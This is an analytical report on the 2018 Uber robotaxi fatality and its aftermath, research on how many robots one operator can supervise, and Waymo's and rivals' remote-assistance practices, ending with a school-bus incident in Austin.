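The work was repetitive. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the car driving itself. Across all its test sites, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. An operator could therefore work for months without seeing the software cause a collision. Operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but it had not designed its software to expect such pedestrians.

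Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned phones. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. From April 2017 to February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who broke the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

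The test group also had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. So nobody whose main job was safety was weighing these decisions together, even though each decision left more to the person in the driver's seat.

### Would an attentive operator have prevented the death?

At first the Tempe police suggested that the crash was unavoidable. The dash-camera video seemed to support this, because Herzberg appears out of the darkness just before the impact, as IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* describes. But in their full report, the police later called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to a news account quoted by AZ Bike Law, a site that follows cycling law in Arizona.

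The video does not reliably show what a person could have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in it about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so the test shows only that Herzberg could have been visible from far away.

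The road curved until the car was 3.9 seconds and 74 metres from the point of impact. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so even an attentive one might not have noticed Herzberg before then. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

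The 1.9-second limit is stricter than necessary. It appears to be the time to impact minus the car's full stopping time of 2.1 seconds, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at its original speed. The car needed about 21 metres to stop, so the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

Green argues that many ordinary drivers would also have hit Herzberg, and that someone supervising automation would have done worse. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green cites a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle appeared from the left. People driving manually responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. The participants had been in the simulator for only 40 minutes, and Green expects slower responses after months of uneventful work.

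Even an operator who took 2.4 seconds to react after the curve would have braked just in time, about 1.5 seconds before the impact and slightly earlier than Volvo's automatic brakes did in the simulation. But real operators do not always brake with full force, and a person in dark clothes at night is harder to notice than a vehicle. Still, full braking that began only three-quarters of a second before the impact would have cut the speed from 39 mph to about 23, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive at the lower speed.

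The evidence therefore supports the NTSB's "likely", but not the police's certainty. It does not support Green's claim in *Death By Uber 4* that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". Green concedes elsewhere that Vasquez would have had better odds of avoiding Herzberg if she had been watching the road. He makes a stronger point when he questions how realistic it was to expect an operator to be attentive at that moment, after so many uneventful loops.

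### The dispute over blame

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It said Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

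The legal consequences fell mainly on Vasquez. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, which Fortune (2018) noted avoided a court precedent on liability. Wamsley reported the next year, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, that a county prosecutor had decided Uber was not criminally liable. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article on the case, notes that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

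Green calls the NTSB's conclusion astonishing because the agency's own analysis supports a different one. The agency accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and that Uber had put Vasquez in that position. Green argues that if inattention was the predictable result of the job, the cause lies with those who designed the job, who knew far more than Vasquez and had months, rather than seconds, to prevent the crash.

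Green suspects that investigators blame whoever acted last and look no further, because they can always say that the person at the controls should have acted differently. He cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in 26 of which the agency had named a human as the cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency", because it makes a normal response to monotonous work sound like a character flaw.

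The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The idea fits the outcome in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the lowest-ranking person involved. It fits less well with how much control Vasquez had. She could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel, and would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road. But she had no control over the crew size, the factory automatic braking system or the software's lack of warnings.

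The reply to both arguments is that Vasquez did more than let her mind wander. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, according to the streaming service's records. She knew that Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch a screen. The prosecutor told the court, "The defendant had one job and one job only" (Newsday, 2023). On this view, watching television was unreasonable even if the job made it hard to stay alert.

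Vasquez denied that she was watching the show. Her lawyers said it was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she read a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log shows no activity at the time. The camera did not capture what she was looking at. If it was a work message, Uber bears more of the responsibility because it gave a lone operator a reason to look away.

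Green argues that it doesn't matter whether Vasquez was watching television or reading work messages, because either way she had learned from experience that looking away was safe. He adds that she could expect the car to request help in good time, as a Level 3 system should. This second argument is weak because Uber, although it was developing a Level 4 system, gave its test operators the duties of a Level 2 driver. It trained them to watch the road constantly and to intervene without waiting for an alert.

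Better evidence on how other operators behaved would help settle the disagreement. Green's claim that the job produced the behaviour would have strong support if most operators looked away as often as Vasquez did. If few did, her own choices would explain more. Uber had recordings that could have answered this, but seldom reviewed them.

Even if Vasquez was guilty of endangerment, Uber's safeguard could still have been a bad one. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, criticised both Vasquez and Uber in a statement attached to the NTSB's report. He wrote that Vasquez knew the phone rule, that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and that Uber should have checked whether operators were obeying the rule. The criticism of Uber is more useful for preventing another crash, because convicting one operator may deter others from using their phones but doesn't change the job.

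### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The chime might have come too late in Vasquez's final glance to save Herzberg. But Vasquez had looked down for more than 20 seconds on her previous loop in Tempe, and a supervisor who received that report could have ordered her to return.

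Uber also changed the car so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, by moving its own radars to another frequency and setting rules for which system's braking command took priority. The new software remembered an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the car's existing sensors could have provided enough information to prevent the crash, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle other situations, because Uber wrote it knowing exactly how the crash had happened.

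The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments for adequate safeguards, including checks on operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application from every company and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system.

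Arizona's rules had relied heavily on the human in the car. Under an order that the governor signed less than three weeks before the crash, companies testing empty cars had to declare in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system failed. Companies with a person on board did not have to declare anything, so Uber never filed a statement. Pennsylvania took a stricter approach after the crash. For tests above 25 mph, its guidance called for either a second person in the car or enhanced training for a lone operator. The state's permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there in 2019 had one and used two-person crews.

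According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency closed its recommendation to the state administrators' association in December 2020 and the one to Uber in April 2024. By then Uber no longer had a self-driving unit, having announced its sale to Aurora, another developer, in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) puts the price at $4 billion. The NTSB lists no closing date for the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona. It says that the federal safety assessments are still voluntary, that NHTSA does not evaluate them, and that many contain little meaningful safety information.

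## Experiments on how many robots one person can direct

Uber's test cars in Tempe had one person each, but a person supervising several machines has to leave some unwatched while attending to others. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision since the early 2000s, mostly with simulated search robots and drones. Their main measure is fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct before performance falls below a set standard.

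### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from the share of a person's attention that each robot needs. A robot left alone eventually performs worse because it finishes its instructions, drifts off course or gets stuck. Neglect time (NT) is how long it performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to set it right, including the time to understand the problem.

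Each robot therefore takes up IT minutes of the person's time in every cycle of NT + IT minutes. Fan-out (FO) is the number of robots whose demands fill the whole cycle:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. While the first robot works, the operator gives a minute to each of the other ten, then returns to the first just as it needs help again. A car that someone steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one. By this formula, Waymo's ratio of about 1:43 would require a neglect time at least 42 times the interaction time.

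Raising neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so it needs less attention but also gets less done. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours but take so long to instruct that its fan-out falls.

### Robots that wait for help

The operator in this example always arrives on time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one (WTQ), or because the operator has not noticed or understood its problem (WTSA, where SA stands for situation awareness). Their equations are:

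WT = Σ WTQᵢ (i = 1 to X) + Σ WTSAⱼ (j = 1 to Y)

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

X is the number of queues that form, and Y is the number of periods when the operator is unaware of a problem. WTI is the robot's wait while the operator works out a solution. Cummings and Mitchell count it as part of interaction time, so the denominator is IT + WT. If each interaction in the earlier example involves one minute of waiting, fan-out falls from 11 to 10/(1 + 1) + 1 = 6.

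That answer is right if the operator wastes the minute by failing to notice the robot. If the robot is in a queue, the operator spends the minute helping another robot, and the formula already includes that work as interaction time. The formula therefore probably underestimates how many robots one person can direct when robots have to queue. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

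To measure the waits, they had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person used one of four displays: a table of text, a timeline, a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods, or a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

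Unnoticed problems caused 63% of waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% for operators whose drones fired automatically and by up to 67% for those using the other displays. Operators who received suggestions struggled most, because they kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted conflicts and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more certain, because their share did not differ significantly between displays.

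### What people managed in experiments

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in 2004 by giving people 18 simulated robots, more than they could use, and counting how many were moving on average. Participants had to find ten targets in a maze, directing each robot by dragging its goal marker. Simple robots headed straight for the goal and stopped at any obstacle. Bouncing robots could get past some obstacles, and planning robots could see nearby obstacles and choose a route around them. Some early participants took their payment without trying hard, so Olsen and Wood switched to eight-person races with cash prizes.

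| Robot | Fan-out, dense maze | Fan-out, more open maze | Fan-out, dense maze that did not fit on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

With the same type of planning robot, one person could direct between four and nine robots, depending on the maze and the screen. The number of vehicles one person can supervise on quiet suburban roads may therefore be too high for a crowded city centre.

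The experiment also tested the formula. Olsen and Wood could not see when a person was thinking about a robot, so they estimated interaction time by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. The result should be the same for all three robots, since people controlled them in the same way. It was roughly the same in the two mazes that fit on the screen. But when they varied the speed of the bouncing robots, the estimate was about 40% higher for the slowest robots than for the fastest. People could keep more of the slow robots moving at once, and choosing among more robots and remembering what each is doing probably takes extra time. If so, interaction time grows with the fleet, and a formula that holds it constant will overestimate how many robots one person can direct.

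In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) varied the number of robots directly. Twelve people used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robots still inside. Warning symbols showed which robots needed instructions, so people were largely supervising on request.

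People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more with eight than with six. They lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six when each object earned one point and each lost robot took one away. Crandall and Cummings note that the best size depends on the relative value of objects and robots. If losing a robot meant crashing a car with passengers in it, the penalty would be far larger and the best team would probably be smaller.

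They then checked whether four published methods could predict the best team size from measurements at a single size. None did so consistently. The original formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams, because neglect time was longer in those teams. People with a few robots kept correcting ones that were still making progress, while people with many left them alone for longer. The formula with waiting times gave steadier estimates, but they were too low, as one would expect if that formula counts queues twice.

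Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace part of the problem to the definition of neglect time, which mixes what the robot can do with what the person thinks it can do. Suppose a robot can work alone for ten minutes but its operator trusts it for only five. The operator returns after five minutes, so fan-out is 6 instead of 11. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. Some of that loss in fan-out may be worth accepting for safety, because an operator who checks early might catch an error the robot has not detected.

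A related dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), adds that the older models assume a person deals with one robot at a time. They therefore don't account for a single command that stops a whole fleet, which might take no longer than stopping one machine.

### Why operators need spare time

Operator utilisation is the share of time a person spends actively working on the task. At the fan-out limit it is 100%, because the operator goes from one robot to the next without a pause. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse above 70%. In the ten-minute example, each robot takes one-eleventh of the operator's time, so a 70% ceiling would reduce the limit from 11 robots to seven.

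Even a tireless operator would need spare time, because robots fail at unpredictable times. Mau and Dolan, in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control*, point out that a formula based on averages ignores the moments when several robots need help at once. The table uses a standard queueing calculation to show how much this matters. It keeps the averages of ten minutes and one minute but lets both times vary randomly, and it assumes that the operator notices every request immediately.

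| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 0.6 minutes | 5.2 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.1 minutes | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 2.1 minutes | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 4.6 minutes | 9.6 |

With 11 robots, the simple formula predicts no waiting. When the times vary, a robot waits more than two minutes on average, even though the operator is idle 16% of the time. The calculation assumes that robots fail independently, so the waits would be much longer if a power cut or network failure made many of them need help at once.

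The table also shows how the true limit can exceed fan-out. Because an operator with 11 robots still has some idle time, adding four more raises the number working from 8.4 to 9.6. In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) found through mathematics and simulation that when task lengths vary, the largest manageable team is always at least as large as fan-out. This is consistent with the finding that people manage fewer robots than the formula predicts, because Mau took the neglect and interaction times as given, while Perkins and colleagues found that people do not use all of a robot's ability to work alone.

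Robots wait longer for advice when one person directs more of them. A wait of four and a half minutes takes a little working time from a planetary rover, but a car stopped in a junction for that long can block an ambulance.

The order in which an operator answers requests also affects how long robots are out of action. In an example from Mau and Dolan, two robots stop at the same moment, and one needs ten minutes of help and the other five. Helping the ten-minute robot first leaves the two out of action for a combined 25 minutes, while starting with the five-minute robot reduces this to 20. Their scheduling method builds on this principle of helping the quickest first, and it treats every robot as equally urgent. A fleet of cars would need a different rule, because an operator should attend first to a car on a railway crossing, even if it takes longest to move.

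Giving operators spare time can also improve the robots' work. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. Some also had to clear mines outdoors, using eight additional robots. In the bombs-only task, people working alone kept an average of 3.5 robots active, while those in pairs kept 2.2 active each. In the harder task, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure and answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than those working alone, which suggests they had attention to spare.

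The pairs did not get better results from this. In the harder task, a pair found about 30 mines and a person working alone found 28. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task, since most mines lay near building entrances and the rest were hard to find. They therefore used a simulation to explore what spare capacity could achieve. In it, an operator with time left over could return to a robot before its performance fell to the minimum, and total performance peaked when the operator used only half their capacity. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for coordination effort.

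That comparison uses twice as many people, so a company would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth the extra wages. The figure of one-half also depends on the model's assumptions, including that robots improve steadily while someone attends to them. The case for having some spare capacity is stronger than the case for that specific figure, because shorter queues alone would justify some.

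### Sharing robots between operators

A company with several supervisors can give each of them a fixed group of machines or let any of them answer any request. In queueing theory, a shared queue usually means shorter waits. With the averages used in the table, a robot would wait about 65 seconds on average if two operators had eight robots each. If they shared all 16, the average wait would fall to about 33 seconds, because one operator would no longer sit idle while the other had a queue.

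Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, studied 48 people working in pairs. Each pair supervised 24 simulated robots that searched a disaster area and sent back video. The operators had to spot victims in the video and mark them on a map. Half the pairs shared all 24 robots, and in the other half each person supervised 12.

Sharing did not significantly change how many victims the pairs found or missed, or how many errors they made. But it reduced the workload people reported, mainly for the more heavily loaded member of each pair. Pairs who shared robots also talked more, for an average of 178 seconds per 25-minute session, compared with 53 seconds for pairs who did not. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more tended to make fewer errors, perhaps because they corrected each other or because more careful pairs also talked more.

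Gao and colleagues then built a simulation that reproduced the results and used it to test other conditions. When one operator took longer over each task, their working time rose to about three times their partner's if the robots were divided between them, but only about one and a half times if they shared the robots. Sharing helped less when work arrived evenly. It could even make the workload less equal if one operator responded slowly and left requests for the other. Each team in the experiment had only two operators, and Gao and colleagues expect coordination to become harder as teams grow.

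### The cost of switching between machines

An operator who turns to a new machine first has to work out where it is, what it is trying to do and what has gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count this as part of interaction time but could not measure how much time it adds, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

The experiment by Gao and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. In some sessions, the system alerted operators after 30 seconds with one robot, suggesting that they move on. In others, it forced them to switch to a randomly chosen robot five seconds after the alert. After a victim appeared on camera, pairs whose robots were divided between them took an average of 88 seconds to mark the location with the suggestion, 103 seconds with no alert and 129 seconds with forced switching. Gao and colleagues suggest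 that the forced switches interrupted people's work and that they then needed time to find their bearings again.

Software might reduce this burden by preparing the operator in advance. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant for people who supervise driverless fleets. Each car sends a message with the nearby road layout, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its planned path. A language model on a remote server then describes the scene, judges the plan and rates the need for human intervention from 0 to 10. The operator can use the ratings to decide which car to help first and read the description before taking over. Each message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the camera images.

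In the fan-out equation, the description could shorten interaction time, and the rating could shorten the wait before the operator notices a problem. In the example with one minute of waiting, a description that saved 15 seconds per interaction would raise fan-out from 6 to 6.7. Ratings that cut the wait to 15 seconds would raise it from 6 to 9. Directing the operator's attention to the right car could therefore matter more than explaining the scene, which fits the finding that unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting.

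So far Peng and colleagues have tested FleetAgent only on recorded driving data. They took scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of drives, and created flawed plans by replacing the human driver's manoeuvre with a different one, such as speeding up behind a slower car. People checked and corrected a safety rating for each plan. FleetAgent's rating was too low, or more than two points too high, in 12.1% of cases. The figure for the best general-purpose model tested for comparison was 13.6%, so FleetAgent was only modestly more accurate. No operators have used the system in a trial, so there is no evidence yet that it lets one person supervise more cars.

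FleetAgent also took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond, during which a car at 40 mph travels nearly 80 metres. That is fast enough to help a stopped car but too slow for most emergencies. The assistant receives only what the car's own software has detected, so if it had been monitoring the Uber car in Tempe, it would have received the same changing and mistaken classifications of Elaine Herzberg that misled the car.

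### What fan-out leaves out

Fan-out measures how much work a team gets done, which can be high even if the robots occasionally do something disastrous. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots could not crash. A robot also counts as working acceptably until its performance visibly drops, so the formula is valid only if the robot or the operator can detect when the robot needs help. In the fatal Uber crash, the car would have seemed to need no attention until about a second before impact.

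An operator at the limit of 11 robots attends to each for one minute in eleven. If a robot makes a sudden, dangerous error that it does not detect, the operator has only about a 9% chance of attending to it at that moment. With five robots, the chance would be at most 20%, if the operator divided all of their time equally. Modest changes in the ratio therefore do little to protect people from such errors, although they can greatly shorten the wait for a robot that has signaled for help.

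The number of robots one person can direct also depends on whether a robot can wait safely. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) imagines one operator supervising three cars that can drive themselves except at roundabouts, where the operator must take over. If the cars can pull over, a second car waits until the operator is free. If they have to keep moving, a planner must space them so that no two reach a roundabout at once. If surrounding traffic can change that spacing, Nickerson and Skiena conclude that the cars should cross the city one at a time. The safe fan-out is then one, however long the cars can drive themselves between roundabouts.

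## Waymo's remote assistance service

Waymo's driverless taxis can usually stop or keep driving while they wait for a person to help, unlike the cars in Nickerson and Skiena's roundabout example. This lets a small pool of remote assistance agents serve thousands of cars.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, and its software can't tell which lane they close. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and a 2026 letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, to Senator Edward Markey describe what happens next:

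1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It may do this even when it is confident enough to proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
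5. The software compares the advice with its own view of the road, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

McNamara says the answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software has usually resolved the question by then. The wireless link accounts for little of the wait, because a round trip typically takes about 0.3 seconds to a centre in the United States and 0.5 seconds to one abroad. The agent probably spends longer reading and thinking.

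In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a remote agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car proceeds once the road is clear. Cars should check agents' advice this way, and this one could because it had detected the cyclist itself.

### What agents can and cannot stop

Waymo's descriptions of the service don't mention a button for braking a moving car. When a stopped car requests permission to proceed, an agent's answer can keep it there. After a collision, an alert should reach an agent in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not the agent confirms the crash. The car also looks for a safe place to pull over if it loses its connection.

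A crash in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, shows how work is divided between Waymo's cars and its remote agents. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near a school and crossed the road quickly between queuing vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph a car covers 23 metres in three seconds, so asking the agent what to do could not have helped the girl.

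Waymo gives the most difficult incidents to an Event Response Team of its most senior agents, all based in the United States. The team deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. It can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get out of a lane on a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used this feature outside training.

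When a car won't move itself and needs to go further than remote staff can move it, someone has to go to it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into a Waymo at the scene of a shooting. Even with help from Waymo's staff, the officer took nearly a minute to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes, which is a long time for an ambulance crew to wait, even if it is quick for a breakdown.

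Unlike the safety driver in Tempe, the agents do short, active tasks. A tired agent can log out, and the system then sends requests to someone else. This should protect agents from the long periods of uneventful monitoring that wear down attention. Waymo measures their accuracy and handling time, though timing them could encourage them to rush. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, visiting one centre for several days, and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance.

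### How many cars each agent serves

The ratio of 1:43 compares the roughly 70 agents on duty in February 2026 with the whole fleet of 3,000 cars, including those that were charging, parked or under repair. About half of the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half worked in two cities in the Philippines.

Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of how many cars are driving at once. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars averaged 10 mph in city traffic, including stops, about 2,400 would be driving at a typical moment, or 34 for each agent. If they averaged 20 mph, there would be about 1,200, or 17 for each agent. The ratio would be higher at busy times unless Waymo put more agents on duty, and Waymo says it plans staffing by city and time of day.

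These agents don't each look after 17 or 34 cars, though. Their workload depends on how often the cars ask for help, which Waymo does not disclose. The staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on that rate. The fleet drives about 340 miles every hour for each agent. If an answer took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each could give 84 answers an hour, or one for every four miles driven. The real rate could be anywhere below that.

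By October the fleet had grown to as many as 4,500 cars, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). No newer count of agents appears to be public. If 70 were still on duty, the ratio for the whole fleet could be as high as 1:64. Waits would not necessarily be longer, because McNamara says requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and Waymo expects them to keep falling.

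A pool of remote staff large enough for ordinary days can still be too small when many cars request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors its remote staff's workload and puts fewer cars into service if the staff become overloaded.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on February 3, 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His questions included how often humans helped the cars and how often this changed what a car did. According to his office, none disclosed how often their staff intervene.

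Waymo called the numbers trade secrets and argued that the raw count of requests would mislead, since the car resolves most of them alone. May Mobility said companies measure these things differently, so their figures aren't comparable. Both objections have some force against publishing a raw count, but less against publishing the share of requests in which a human's answer changed the car's plan, especially if regulators set a common definition.

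A better reason for caution about such figures is that a low rate of requests could mean either that the software is very good or that it fails to request help when it needs it. The rate would therefore be useful only alongside a count of the car's mistakes. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, warns in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that pressure to reduce requests could make cars less safe, because a car that requests help too rarely may do something dangerous on its own.

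Reported delays varied widely. May Mobility gave a figure of 100 to 140 milliseconds each way, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro gave 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla did not provide figures. Markey's office objects that each company has in effect chosen its own safety limit.

Waymo was the exception on licensing because it is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas, and its agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Waymo says it trains them in local American road rules. The office considers this training inadequate and notes that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one. The licence is the more serious concern, since an agent who misunderstands a road sign can give bad advice, while an extra tenth of a second matters little when an answer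 takes several seconds.

The office also notes that several companies' cars pull over when they lose contact with remote staff, and takes this as a sign that the cars depend on human help. The companies say it shows that the cars don't. Aurora, for example, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. A car may well need people to finish its journey but not to stay safe, provided it can find somewhere safe to stop.

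Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, they can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its route and reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive it themselves, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Otherwise they work much as Waymo's staff do, answering a queue of requests and connecting to a car only when the software assigns them to it.

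Tesla's design lets a remote operator move a stranded car out of a junction without waiting for someone to reach it. But the operator's steering and braking commands must travel over a wireless link, and a criminal who broke into the system might be able to use the same controls. Aurora says one advantage of having no remote driving is that an intruder can't steer its trucks from a distance, because even its own staff can't. Tesla says it limits the danger with encryption, checks on the connection and the low speed limit.

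Markey has asked NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, which the NTSB is investigating (HWY26FH007). *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the agency's preliminary account.

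At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the folding signs on the side of the bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

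The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle overtook it and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. In all, six vehicles, five of them driven by humans, passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture, but neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences work overseas. The bus was stopped with its signals on, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have looked much the same. The NTSB has not yet said why the agent made the mistake.

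Why didn't the car reject the answer? The cyclist in Waymo's video was an obstacle that the car could detect for itself. Here the car had asked about the very thing it was unsure of, so it had much less evidence with which to overrule the reply. An invented example shows how a sensible piece of software could go wrong. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the bus is loading, which is odds of 4 to 1. When the agent says no, it updates the odds:

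new odds = old odds × P("No" if the bus is loading) / P("No" if it is not)

If agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time, the new odds that the bus is loading are 4 × 0.01/0.99, or a chance of about 4%. But cars send agents the difficult scenes, and agents probably make more mistakes with those. If they are wrong 10% of the time on scenes like this one, the chance is 31%, and a car that used the agents' average error rate would greatly underestimate it.

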